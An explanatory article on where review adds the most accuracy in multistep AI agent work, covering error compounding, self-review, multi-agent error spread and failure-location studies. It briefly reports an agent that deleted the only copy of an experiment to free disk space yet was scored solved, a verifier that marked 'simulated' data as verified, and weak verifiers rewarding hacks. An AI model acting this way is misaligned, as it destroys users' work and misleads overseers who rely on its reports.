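# Where human review adds the most accuracy in multistep AI work

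## What does it mean for review to add accuracy at a stage?

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a large language model, that works through a task by taking actions such as searching, opening files and running programs. It reads the result of each action and chooses the next one. Agents now write software, analyse data and prepare reports that several people used to work on. This work forms a pipeline, a chain of stages in which each uses what earlier ones produced. A reviewer, who may be a person or another model, can check any stage but rarely has time to check all of them. Review adds accuracy at a stage if a check there makes the final result more likely to be correct.

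For example, a bicycle maker asks an agent for a market report on whether to start selling electric cargo bikes in the Netherlands. The brief is this request, including its goal, inputs and constraints. The agent draws up a plan to find out how many such bikes people buy each year, at what price, and how fast sales are growing. It then retrieves trade statistics and company accounts, copies figures from them, multiplies units by prices, calculates a growth rate and recommends entering the market. A run, which many papers call a trajectory, is one complete attempt, from the brief to the recommendation.

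The retrieved documents and the copied figures are raw outputs, which the model produces directly from source material. The plan and the calculations are intermediate steps. The recommendation is a derived conclusion, since it rests on everything before it. If the agent copies 48,000 bikes where the source has 43,000, it makes a root error, which is a fresh mistake. The wrong market value and growth rate that follow are cascade errors, even though the arithmetic is correct. Annotators read each step of the labelled runs in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) and recorded where the first mistake, the earliest incorrect step, fell, or that the run had none.

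### Where a reviewer can stand

The bicycle maker's reviewer could question the brief before any work starts, approve the plan, compare the copied figures with the documents, redo the calculations, or read only the finished report. The reviewer can see different things at each point. When checking the figures, the reviewer has the source table open, but a growth rate in the finished report has to be traced backwards.

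*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways of arranging checks on agents that write code, sorted into four positions: instructions before the work begins, reminders during the work, a gate when the agent tries to finish, and a review by a separate model before anyone accepts the result. The agent checks its own work in the first three positions, so comparing them with the fourth mixes the effect of timing with the effect of who does the checking.

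### Three uses of checking

People put the judgement "this step is wrong" to three uses, and a finding about one need not hold for the others.

Developers can use feedback from review to train a model. This is called process supervision when the feedback covers each intermediate step, and outcome supervision when it covers only the final result. A verifier is a model or program that judges whether a step or result is correct. A reward model is a verifier that gives scores, which developers use to train a model or to choose among its answers. For example, an agent can write twenty reports and a verifier can pick one. A reviewer can also correct work in progress, so that the agent replaces a wrong sales figure before calculating anything from it. The survey *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (2026) similarly distinguishes verifiers used as hard constraints, as checkpoints between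 stages, and as part of a training reward.

*AgentV-RL* (2026) tested the same verifiers in two of these roles. A small model wrote 128 solutions to each problem. In one test the verifiers chose among all 128, and in another they guided the repeated revision of a single solution from that pool. To choose well, a verifier has to rank a correct answer above the wrong ones, but it doesn't have to be able to repair an answer. Choosing cannot help if all the answers are wrong, as they probably will be if the brief itself contains the mistake. Revision can correct a wrong answer, provided that somebody can produce a better one.

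In training, one judgement can also influence every later run of the model, so it takes very little reviewing effort per run, but a mistake can spread just as widely. The survey warns that a weak verifier can reward "brittle hacks". Even firm evidence that step-by-step feedback trains better models would therefore not settle whether a person with half an hour to review a market report should go through it step by step. The question of where to place a check in a run concerns review used for correction, and the formula for marginal accuracy applies to that use.

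### The gain from one more check

Marginal accuracy is the rise in the probability that the final result is correct from adding one more check at a given stage, with everything else left as it was. For the check to help, several things have to happen in turn. The stage must contain a harmful error, one that would spoil the final result and that no later stage would repair. The reviewer must detect it. Then the agent or the reviewer must fix it, well enough that the final result comes out right. Against this gain stands the false alarm, in which the reviewer judges correct work to be wrong and the agent "repairs" it into an error. In symbols:

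Δ = (H × D × F) − (A × M)

- H is the chance that the stage contains a harmful error that would not be repaired later.
- D is the chance that the reviewer detects such an error when it is there.
- F is the chance that a detected error is then fixed and the final result comes out correct.
- A is the chance that the work is correct and the reviewer flags it anyway.
- M is the chance that such a false alarm turns a correct final result into a wrong one.

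D and F are conditional on what comes before them, so the product does not require the events to be independent. Strictly, the second term should also cover needless repairs to harmless errors, because those repairs carry the same risk.

*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) describes a small experiment that provides every number in the formula. One model attempted 100 olympiad mathematics problems and got 52 right. Different reviewers then read the same solutions, without the correct answers, and accepted or rejected each one. The original model revised each rejected solution once. No later stage could repair errors, so H is the share of wrong answers.

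| | Reviewer from another model family | Same model reviewing itself |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers before review (H) | 48 of 100 | 48 of 100 |
| Wrong answers flagged (D) | 27 of 48 | 41 of 48 |
| Flagged wrong answers repaired (F) | 12 of 27 | 9 of 41 |
| Correct answers flagged (A) | 1 of 100 | 18 of 100 |
| Correct answers then spoiled (M) | 0 of 1 | 3 of 18 |
| Change in accuracy (Δ) | +12 points | +6 points |

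The reviewer from another family gained 0.48 × 0.56 × 0.44, or 12 points, and lost nothing. Self-review gained 9 points and lost 3, so it added less accuracy even though it detected far more of the errors. Its small loss was partly luck. In 15 of its 18 false alarms, the model returned the same correct answer despite the criticism, and in the other three it changed the answer to a wrong one. If all 18 had led to wrong answers, accuracy would have dropped to 43%. With only 100 problems, chance could account for both self-review's net gain of 6 points and the gap between the two reviewers, so the table is better evidence of how the factors combine than of which reviewer is better.

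Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, measured the same factors for ten agents that work through a computer's command line. They rebuilt the state in which each agent first had a complete solution, graded it, and compared the grade with the agent's own checks. On average, the agents detected 61.43% of their wrong solutions and repaired 49.36% of the errors they detected, so roughly three in ten wrong solutions ended up right. The agents also passed 90.25% of their correct solutions. But only about half of the solutions they passed were correct, so a pass was weak evidence of correctness.

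Repair can go much worse. *Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) studied models that revised answers after debating other models or rereading their own work. Across 14 combinations of model, test and method, between 53% and 94% of the changed answers were wrong. The models are more than a year old, and the study counts any changed answer as a detection, even if the change was random. A command-line agent can also run its program and see it fail, which gives it more information than another model's disagreement. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) also separates detection from repair, in its case for lightweight automatic checks during reasoning. The checker flagged 22–72% of incorrect answers, depending on the model, but the model still had to work out what had gone wrong.

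### Which errors are harmful

H is the hardest factor to observe, because it depends on what would have happened without the check. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, give it an exact meaning. They write V(h<sub>t</sub>) for the probability that an agent succeeds if it continues from its history after step t. The harm done at step t is the drop:

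V(h<sub>t−1</sub>) − V(h<sub>t</sub>)

If an agent would succeed in 60% of attempts started just before a step and 20% of those started just after it, the step lowered its chance of success by 40 percentage points. To estimate these success rates, Shen and colleagues restarted a coding agent from many points in 47 failed runs, about 331 times per run, and counted the successes. They also asked four leading models to mark the first mistake in each run. At about two thirds of the marked steps, the chance of success did not drop.

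A reviewer who corrects such a step has fixed a mistake but added no accuracy. In the market report, the mistake might be a competitor's wrong sales figure that the recommendation never uses. The measure also limits F, because undoing a bad step only restores the chance of success that the agent had before it, and the agent can still go wrong afterwards.

Later stages sometimes correct an earlier error without human review. In *Sherlock*, Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025) planted faults at different positions in more than 100 workflows and reran everything downstream. Faults in the final steps did the most damage, since no later step could correct them, followed by faults in the first steps. Faults in the middle did the least, because later steps often corrected them. Planted faults may be easier to notice than natural ones, so later steps could correct a smaller share of errors in ordinary work.

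### Why the most error-prone stage may be the wrong one to check

Suppose that 30% of the agent's market reports contain a wrongly copied figure, but only one in ten of those errors makes the recommendation wrong. Calculations are wrong in 5% of reports, and the plan is wrong in 10%, perhaps because it counts shop sales but leaves out leasing schemes. Either of these errors always makes the recommendation wrong. A perfect reviewer could then raise the accuracy of the recommendations by 3 percentage points by checking the copied figures, 5 by checking the calculations, or 10 by checking the plan.

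The best stage to review depends on the reviewer as well as the pipeline, because real reviewers miss some errors. A reviewer with a spreadsheet might catch 95% of the calculation errors but only 30% of the flaws in the plan, which look like reasonable choices. If every detected error gets fixed, reviewing the calculations adds 4.75 points of accuracy and reviewing the plan adds 3. Errors are most common in the figures, easiest to see in the calculations and most damaging in the plan. A reviewer who knows the Dutch bicycle trade and catches 60% of the planning flaws should review the plan instead, which would add 6 points.

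Experiments also find a gap between where an error enters and where it becomes visible. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model trace the errors in 95 failed runs. The typical error entered 18% of the way through and became visible much later. Errors can also become harder to detect in later stages. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, planted wrong numbers in the first stage of a pipeline that writes financial reports. A model acting as auditor, without the source documents, detected 72.0% of them in the first stage's output and 50.9% in the final report, after other agents had turned the numbers into percentages and prose.

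In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) tested rules for placing human checks, including rules that use only one factor. They split the review of 3,408 conference papers into ten aspects, such as novelty and rigour. A language model scored all ten, and a rule chose a few for human judgement, with the aim of predicting the paper's average review score. The best rule multiplied how much the human judgement varied in ways the model's score did not predict by how strongly that variation predicted the outcome. Three human judgements chosen this way predicted the score about as well as all ten. Choosing by importance alone did significantly worse than choosing at random in 11 of 18 set-ups, and choosing the aspects with the largest expected disagreement also did worse than the combined rule. Some disagreement can be corrected without human judgement, for example by subtracting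 a point when a model marks every paper one point too high. The researchers used a language model to derive the human judgements from existing reviews, so the study did not observe reviewers working under the rule.

### Gain per minute

Review time is scarce because AI speeds up the production of work more than the checking of it. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, September 2026), a survey of scientists by researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, found that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, while the bottleneck in their research moved downstream to experiments and validation. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports that, of 637 scientists, about 44% reported such a shift and 41% a larger backlog of untested hypotheses. Among those who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of the time saved on checking AI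 outputs. The scientists came from online panels, which may overrepresent frequent users, and part of the bottleneck is laboratory work that reading cannot replace.

Much AI output gets no visible follow-up. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million messages from scientists to ChatGPT and found that the scientists followed up on the output after about a third of requests, more often when the request called for greater expertise. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that review capacity does not grow just because agents produce more code, and cites a system at the payments company Stripe that proposes more than 1,300 changes a week.

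A useful comparison between stages therefore divides the gain by the time T that the check takes:

gain per minute = Δ / T

If the expert needs twenty minutes to gain 6 points at the plan, and a colleague needs five minutes to gain 4.75 points at the calculations, the plan check adds more accuracy in total but less per minute. For a model reviewer, tokens (the units of text a model processes) or money can replace minutes. In Tanveer's experiment, both reviewers used roughly 25,000 extra tokens per additional correct answer, although one gained twice as much accuracy in total. A third, much weaker reviewer doubled the number of tokens used and changed no final answer.

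Zhang and colleagues also measured costs relative to running the agent with no added check. On a test of command-line tasks, gates that rejected the agent's first attempt to finish raised average accuracy by 2.1 to 6.0 points at 1.60 to 1.76 times the cost. Review by a separate model raised it by 5.9 to 9.5 points at 1.13 to 1.25 times the cost.

Whether a dearer check is worth buying at all depends on what a wrong result costs. Anand and Singh (2026), in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, derive a rule for a simplified pipeline, which they tested only in simulation. A stage receives faulty input with probability μ and makes a fresh error of its own with probability g; a faulty result costs λ. Moving to a better check pays if

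extra cost ≤ λ × (1 − g) × μ × (rise in the catch rate)

The factor (1 − g) is there because the check catches only inherited errors. If the agent miscalculates the growth rate half the time, even a perfect check of the sales figures adds only half as much accuracy as it otherwise would.

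## How do errors build up over many steps?

The bicycle maker's agent might take 100 steps to produce its market report. The simplest model treats each step as a separate chance to fail. Every step goes wrong with the same probability e, whatever happened before it, and a single error spoils the result. The probability of a correct result after n steps is then

(1 − e)<sup>n</sup>

At an error rate of 1% per step, the agent gets through 100 steps correctly 37% of the time. If a reviewer catches and fixes every error in any ten of those steps, only 90 can still go wrong, and the success rate rises to 40%. Halving the error rate at all 100 steps, perhaps by switching to a better model, raises the success rate from 37% to 61%. A reviewer would have to catch and fix every error in about 50 steps to do as well.

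In this model, the success rate is the product of 100 factors of 0.99, and a perfect check changes one of them to 1. This adds 0.37 percentage points, whichever step is checked. Any advantage of checking one stage over another must therefore come from differences in error rate, dependence between errors, how easy errors are to detect, or cost.

### Error rates that change during a task

If steps differ only in their error rates, it is best to check the one most likely to go wrong. A perfect check on a step with error rate e multiplies the chance of success by 1/(1 − e). *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reconciles a ledger, one transaction per step, while the text it has to keep in view grows. Its error rate rises from about 1% at the start to 5% by the 22nd transaction and 19% by the 100th. Checking the first transaction multiplies the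 chance of success by 1.01, and checking the hundredth multiplies it by 1.23.

Anchan and Sen chose those rates for illustration, but they also ran a ledger task with a real model. They measured how fast the model's errors increased and how much accuracy was lost when one agent summarised its work for a fresh one. From these measurements, they predicted that a chain of fresh agents, each handling five steps, would beat a single agent on ledgers of 20, 50 and 100 steps. The chain did better at all three lengths, and its success rate was within 9 percentage points of the prediction each time.

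It is harder to tell whether error rates rise or fall in agents' work generally. With a constant error rate, an agent reaches a success rate s at a task length of

ln(s) / ln(1 − e)

At a constant error rate of 1% per step, success falls to 80% after about 22 steps and to 50% after about 69. For any small constant error rate, the 80% length is about a third of the 50% length. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord applied this constant-rate model to software tasks, measuring their length by the time a human needs. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, had found that agents' 80% lengths were four to six times shorter than their 50% lengths, so agents did worse on short tasks than a constant rate would suggest. Ord withdrew his hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates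 for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve and found that every AI model's error rate appeared to fall during a task.

That fall may only reflect a mixture of easy and hard tasks. Suppose an agent errs at 0.1% of steps on half its tasks and at 5% on the other half. Its average error rate is 2.6% at the first step. By step 50, most runs on the hard tasks have failed, and the rate among the surviving runs is 0.5%, although the error rate on each task has not changed. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that METR's curve is not enough to tell this mixture from a real decline. Repeated runs of the same task can help, because they show how much the tasks differ.

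In METR's repeated runs, Zhao found no model whose results supported a falling rate. For five leading models in one release of the data, the results pointed to a rate that rises over at least part of the task. In a later release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The analysis assumes that a two-hour task behaves like a one-hour task that goes on for longer. The data therefore give little reason to put checks near the start on the grounds that agents become more reliable later.

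### Errors that follow errors

The independent-error model also assumes that a mistake has no effect on the next step. A two-state model drops this assumption by letting the chance of a wrong step be a after a right step and b after a wrong one. If a and b are equal, errors are independent.

In the long run, the share of wrong steps, w, settles at a constant value. Wrong steps follow right ones at the rate (1 − w)a and wrong ones at the rate wb, so

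w = (1 − w)a + wb

which gives

w = a / (a + 1 − b)

A burst of errors ends at each step with probability 1 − b, so its mean length is

1 / (1 − b)

If a step has a 1% chance of being wrong after a correct step and an 80% chance after a wrong one, nearly 5% of steps are wrong, in bursts that average five steps. A five-step burst might be a root error, such as the wrong sales figure, followed by four cascade errors.

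When errors cluster, more runs are free of errors at the same average error rate. Suppose that 1% of steps are wrong, in bursts averaging five. A burst then starts after only 0.2% of correct steps, and 82% of 100-step runs contain no error, compared with 37% if the same number of errors fall independently. A reviewer who samples single steps at random would find the same 1% in both cases and could not tell how many runs were free of errors. Correcting the first error in a burst before the agent continues prevents about four more on average.

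Song and Cai (2027), in *World Model Science*, found such clustering in practice. At each step, they compared the task state implied by an agent's actions with the true state. On simulated customer-service tasks for a retailer, errors came in bursts more often than independent errors would. Markov models, the family that includes the two-state model, explained part of the pattern. On other tasks, agents kept taking valid actions after their picture of the task had become wrong. Checking only whether each action is valid could therefore miss a whole burst of errors.

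In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's own errors cause further ones. They gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers supplied the plan and all the facts, so the model only had to carry out the steps. All but the two smallest models were almost always right on the first step. Yet by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. At a constant 1% error rate per turn, it would not have reached that point until turn 69.

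The accuracy of individual turns also fell as the runs went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell somewhat even when the history was entirely correct, so length alone had an effect. It fell further as the share of errors rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters handled a long, correct history almost perfectly, but they also made more mistakes when the history contained errors. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. In the two-state model, it makes b larger than a, although the real effect depends on the whole history, not just the previous step.

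Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect. Reasoning also let models handle far longer tasks in a single answer. At 80% accuracy, GPT-5 could carry out 2,176 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. If its errors were independent, GPT-5 made about one per 10,000 steps. Both models date from 2025, and the task is much tidier than a market report. Sinha and colleagues also read failed runs from three agent benchmarks, which involve more realistic work, and judged that 20%, 33% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning.

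Later work found that reasoning does not always protect a model from errors in its context. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models one or two wrong draft solutions, told them to verify each draft, and asked for a new solution. Across eight tasks, performance typically dropped by 10–20%. On ten hard competition problems, one wrong draft lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 65% to 41%, but GPT-5's only from 89% to 88%. These models may have had more to imitate than those in the running-total experiment, because they saw whole solutions rather than only their earlier answers. In an arithmetic puzzle, their new solutions resembled the wrong draft's structure more than solutions written from scratch did.

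Telling the models that the draft was wrong did not remove the effect, but rewriting or filtering out the wrong drafts recovered part of the loss. This is relevant to F, the chance that a detected error leads to a correct result, because a reviewer who finds a bad calculation may need to remove it from the agent's working text as well as point it out.

### Repair by later steps

A later step can be right and still leave an earlier error in place. In the running-total task, one wrong addition makes every later total wrong, even if the model does the remaining additions correctly. To include recovery, the two states can describe the work so far, which either contains a harmful error or does not. Now a is the chance that a step introduces an error into sound work. The chance that faulty work stays faulty is b, so each step repairs it with probability r = 1 − b. The probability of a correct result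 after n steps is

1 − [a / (a + r)] × [1 − (1 − a − r)<sup>n</sup>]

If later steps never repair errors, r is zero and the formula reduces to (1 − a)<sup>n</sup>. If they do repair some, the position of a check matters. For a 100-step task with a = 1%, the table shows how many percentage points of accuracy a perfect check on one step would add if it caught only errors made at that step.

| Chance of repair at each step | Success without review | Gain from checking step 50 | Gain from checking step 90 | Gain from checking step 100 |
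|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 1% | 57% | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 5% | 83% | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.83 |
| 20% | 95% | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.95 |

Even a small chance of repair at each step greatly improves the success rate and makes review more valuable towards the end. An error at step 50 of 100 has 50 more chances to be repaired without review, while an error at the last step has none. This fits Ro and colleagues' finding that faults planted in the final steps of a workflow did the most damage, but it does not explain why faults in the first steps did the second most. Some early errors must be harder to repair than others, which a single repair rate cannot capture.

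*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) traced 1,403 naturally occurring errors through 1,259 runs of agents that used websites and desktop software. Two models labelled the errors and three researchers checked the labels. The agents repaired 54.8% of the errors without outside help in a set of browser and desktop tasks, and 32.8% in a separate set of web tasks. Half of the repairs took no more than two steps in the first set and three in the second, although the slowest took 78.

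A constant repair rate would not produce these numbers. For half the repairs to happen within two steps, the rate would have to be about 30% per step, and agents would then repair 97% of errors within ten steps. Some runs may have ended before the agent could make a repair, but the pattern suggests that agents fix many errors quickly and others hardly ever. The errors that last are the ones worth a reviewer's time, and checking for them early is worth more than the table implies. An agent will probably notice if it opens the wrong spreadsheet, but if it leaves leasing schemes out of its plan, later steps may not reveal the omission.

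Newer models may also leave less for the reviewer to repair. Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 45.6% of its errors in the first set of tasks and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 65.9%. Repairing only some errors helped little. Agents completed 60.0% of the tasks in which they repaired every error, 18.0% of those in which they repaired some, and 20.6% of those in which they repaired none. Part of the difference is probably because easier tasks make both repair and completion more likely.

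Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, surveyed 1,547 papers on long tasks and concluded that independent compounding is "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". They found departures from it in both directions. In one simulation, agents ran a vending-machine business over very long runs. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes fell into a loop from which it rarely recovered. A smooth decline in the average success rate can hide this split between successful runs and collapses.

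The kinds of error also change as tasks get longer. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) lengthened tasks in a controlled way and collected more than 3,100 runs in four domains. As tasks grew, planning errors and memory failures, such as forgetting a constraint, came to dominate. A 100-step report therefore needs different checks from a ten-step one, with more attention to whether the agent is still following the brief.

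### Errors passed between agents

Many pipelines divide work among several agents, and an error can spread through their messages. In *From Spark to Fire* (2026), researchers planted an error in the instructions of the first agent in a team and counted how many agents adopted it. When the agents worked in a chain, the error passed from one to the next. Receiving it from several other agents made an agent more likely to accept it. If three agents each have an independent 30% chance of passing on a wrong sales figure to a fourth, the chance that the fourth adopts it is 1 − 0.7<sup>3</sup>, or 66%.

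In the largest comparison of team structures, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT (2025) tested 260 combinations of model, structure and benchmark, with the same tools, prompts and computing budget. The benchmarks covered web research, finance, planning in the game Minecraft, office tasks, software repair and command-line work. In independent teams, the agents worked separately and the system joined their outputs without comparing them. In centralised teams, a coordinating agent divided the work and cross-checked the results. Agents in decentralised teams debated with each other, and hybrid teams combined a coordinator with direct exchanges between agents.

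| Structure | Error amplification in the run records | Average success rate | Failures relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |
| Centralised | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |

The figure of 17.2 is an estimate, based on the text the agents produced, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. It does not mean that independent teams failed 17 times as often. The last column, calculated from the average success rates, compares actual failures. Independent teams failed about 18% more often than a single agent, and centralised teams failed about as often as a single agent. Kim and colleagues themselves put the increase in failures at roughly 1.1 to 1.3 times. Once they accounted for other features of the teams, such as efficiency, the amplification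 figure did not significantly predict success.

A simple bound also shows that the two measures must differ. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) considers a team of n agents that each fail independently with probability p, where the team fails if any error goes uncaught. The team's failure rate is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, which is at most np, so failures can rise at most n-fold. The teams in the main comparison had no more than four agents, far too few for a 17-fold rise. If a coordinator catches each error with probability d, the limit falls to n(1 − d). Four agents whose coordinator catches three errors in four would therefore fail no more often than one agent working on one part.

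The effect of coordination depended on the task. In financial analysis, where agents could study revenue, costs and market conditions separately, centralised teams raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. In Minecraft planning, where each action depends on the last, centralised teams lowered the success rate from 56.8% to 28.2%, and independent teams lowered it to 17.0%. Centralised teams also needed nearly four times as many turns as a single agent.

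The coordinator caught some kinds of error better than others. Agents lost track of earlier information in 24.1% of cases in independent teams and 8.3% in centralised ones. Accumulated numerical errors fell much less, from 23.2% to 18.3%. A coordinator that reads everyone's summaries may notice that one agent has left out leasing schemes, but if an agent miscopies 43,000 as 48,000, the wrong figure looks as plausible as the right one unless somebody opens the source.

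## Where do the decisive errors begin, and when do they show?

Formulas for the growth of errors take the error rate as given, so someone has to read a run step by step to find where errors enter it. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* analyses 2,518 runs that people annotated this way. These runs are the source of TRAVERSE, a benchmark released in September 2026. Agents repaired software in 565 of the runs, analysed biological data in 102 and used a computer in 1,851, which here means working in a command-line terminal, for example to set up a server. Most of the agents ran on models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

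A step counted as wrong if it met three conditions. The agent had to commit to something, so reading a file could not be a mistake. The choice had to be wrong on the evidence available at that point. It also had to lead away from any path that could still solve the task. Two annotators independently looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the two annotators' agreement was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on where it was.

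The third condition cannot have been strict, because agents still solved the task in 343 (30.5%) of the runs that contained a first mistake. The researchers count these as recoveries. In 38.5% of the runs with a first mistake, the agent never noticed it, according to a language model that read the agent's later reasoning.

Annotators could not find a first mistake in another 588 failed runs, about 43% of all failures. The researchers describe such failures as the gradual result of several weak decisions. A reviewer who fixed every first mistake would not change any of these runs.

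### Root errors and cascade errors

A language model sorted 6,967 wrong steps from the software and computer-use runs into ten families. It also labeled each step as a root error or a cascade error, and a second model's labels agreed reasonably well with these (0.64 on the same scale). The table shows memory errors and four of the largest families.

| Kind of error | Share of all wrong steps | Root errors within this kind |
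|---|---|---|
| Action | 45.1% | 35% |
| Planning and strategy | 24.0% | 46% |
| Reasoning | 10.8% | 69% |
| Tools and environment | 6.9% | 75% |
| Memory | 1.2% | 74% |

Action errors include commands that the system rejects and repetitions of a command that has already failed. They are the most common errors and the easiest to see, but about two thirds of them result from something earlier. If an agent wrongly assumes that a program is installed, it may issue five commands that all fail, so one false assumption produces five action errors. Fixing the commands one at a time would not help, because the agent would keep issuing new ones based on the same assumption.

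First mistakes show the same pattern. Planning and reasoning errors account for 46% of first mistakes but 35% of all mistakes, while action errors account for 24% of first mistakes and 45% of all mistakes. Still, action errors are so common that they include about 1,100 root errors, compared with about 770 for planning and 520 for reasoning. A reviewer who read only the plans and the reasoning would miss roughly three in five root errors.

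Root errors fall from 58% of errors in the first third of a run to 39% in the last. If a growth rate near the end of the market report looks wrong, the reviewer should therefore suspect the figures behind it as well as the calculation.

### Bursts of wrong steps

The step labels also give values of a and b for the two-state model. The observed shares in the table come from the same 2,416 software and computer-use runs.

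| | Software | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong step after a right one (a) | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Wrong step after a wrong one (b) | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Mean length of a burst in the model | 1.7 steps | 2.4 steps |
| Wrong steps, predicted by the model | 4.8% | 11.2% |
| Wrong steps, observed | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Runs with no wrong step, predicted at average length | 40% | 18% |
| Runs with no wrong step, observed | 54% | 55% |

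The model predicts the share of wrong steps well, but this is almost guaranteed because a and b come from the same labels. The number of runs without any wrong step is a better test, and the model fails it, badly for computer use. Differences in run length explain only part of the gap. Errors are more concentrated in some runs, and more often absent from others, than a single pair of values for a and b can reproduce.

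A wrong step was 11 to 14 times as likely after a wrong step as after a right one. One likely reason is that tasks differ in difficulty. A hard task makes both steps more likely to be wrong, even if neither error causes the other. A reviewer who corrects one error therefore cannot expect to cut the risk of the next by that factor. Sinha and colleagues' experiment, which planted errors in a model's history, is better evidence that errors cause further errors.

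Each label also applies only to its own step, so later steps can be right while the result stays wrong, as in the running-total task. In computer use, the step after a wrong one was right 41.9% of the time, but agents solved the task in only 19% of the runs with a mistake. These values of a and b therefore describe how wrong steps cluster, not how often an agent repairs its work.

### Failures that look like success

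Annotators labelled the last step correct in 84.1% of the failed software and computer-use runs. The researchers call these failures silent. The last step may just be saving a file or submitting the work, which an agent can do correctly whatever the file contains, so someone who reads only the end of such a run sees nothing wrong.

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case. An agent had to build a website inside a folder managed by a version-control program. At step 2, its command to enter the folder failed without printing a message, so the agent assumed the command had worked and built the whole site in the wrong place. The first error message appeared at step 23, when the agent tried to store the finished pages and the program reported that there was no managed folder there.

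Zhao and colleagues annotated 1,184 failed terminal runs with a median length of 27 steps. At the median, the decisive error came at step 7, the point after which the agent never got back on course at step 12, and the first visible sign of trouble at step 16. The median first mistake in TRAVERSE's failed computer-use runs also came at step 7, but this is not independent confirmation, because TRAVERSE draws on the same collection that most of Zhao and colleagues' runs come from.

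A passing result can also hide damage. In one TRAVERSE run, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The agent then completed its task, and the automatic check scored the run as solved.

### Why software agents recover more often

After a first mistake, agents recovered and solved the task in 30.5% of runs overall, but the rate was 72% for software runs and 19% for computer-use runs. Software agents recovered more often even though they overlooked 76% of their mistakes, while computer-use agents usually noticed theirs. Within each domain, recovery rates differed by no more than two percentage points whether or not agents had noticed the mistake.

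The researchers attribute the contrast to feedback. A software agent can run the project's tests, which expose mistakes its reasoning missed and confirm its repairs. An agent in a terminal may suspect that it has set up a server wrongly but have no comparable way to find out how to fix it. The market report is like the terminal case, because no test fails when the plan leaves out leasing schemes.

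Another possible explanation, based on the published counts, is that many of the labelled mistakes in software did little harm even when they weren't repaired. Software runs succeeded about 76% of the time without a labelled mistake and about 72% of the time with one. In computer use, the rates were about 50% and 19%. The researchers did not vary the feedback while keeping the tasks the same, and they call their comparison of domains directional.

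If a reviewer corrected every first mistake, and corrected runs then succeeded as often as runs without mistakes, these rates suggest that accuracy would rise by roughly 2 percentage points in software and 14 in computer use. Both figures are too high if agents make more mistakes on harder tasks, because corrected runs on those tasks would still fail more often than the average clean run.

### Evidence that nobody used

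In November 2026, Wang, Wen and colleagues published a study of 95 failed runs from six systems in which several agents work together, mostly on research questions. A separate instance of the language model Claude read each run in full and filled in a form with 38 fields, including the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure. The researchers have no human annotations on the same form, but for 88 of the runs they could compare Claude's location for the error with a decisive step that people had marked before. The two matched in 40 runs, and Claude's was later in 11. In the other 37 it was earlier, usually because a plan or list of facts already contained the wrong assumption that the agents later acted on.

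The median entry point of 18% is less striking than it sounds because many of the runs were short. Fifty-nine of the 95 runs came from a group with a median length of nine steps, and 18% of the way through a nine-step run is only the second step.

In 68 runs (72%), the record contained evidence of the error before the run failed. In 88% of these, no agent acted on the evidence. Agents had the evidence but never mentioned it in 41 runs, and in 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. In one case, a verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

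The sample contains only failures, so it leaves out runs that recovered because of such evidence. Zhao and colleagues compared successful and failed runs and found error signals about equally often in both (74% and 72%). Before recovery became impossible, agents responded to at least one signal in 92% of the successful runs but only 37% of the failed ones. Attention to existing evidence therefore seems to distinguish successful runs from failed ones, although easier tasks may also produce signals that are easier to act on.

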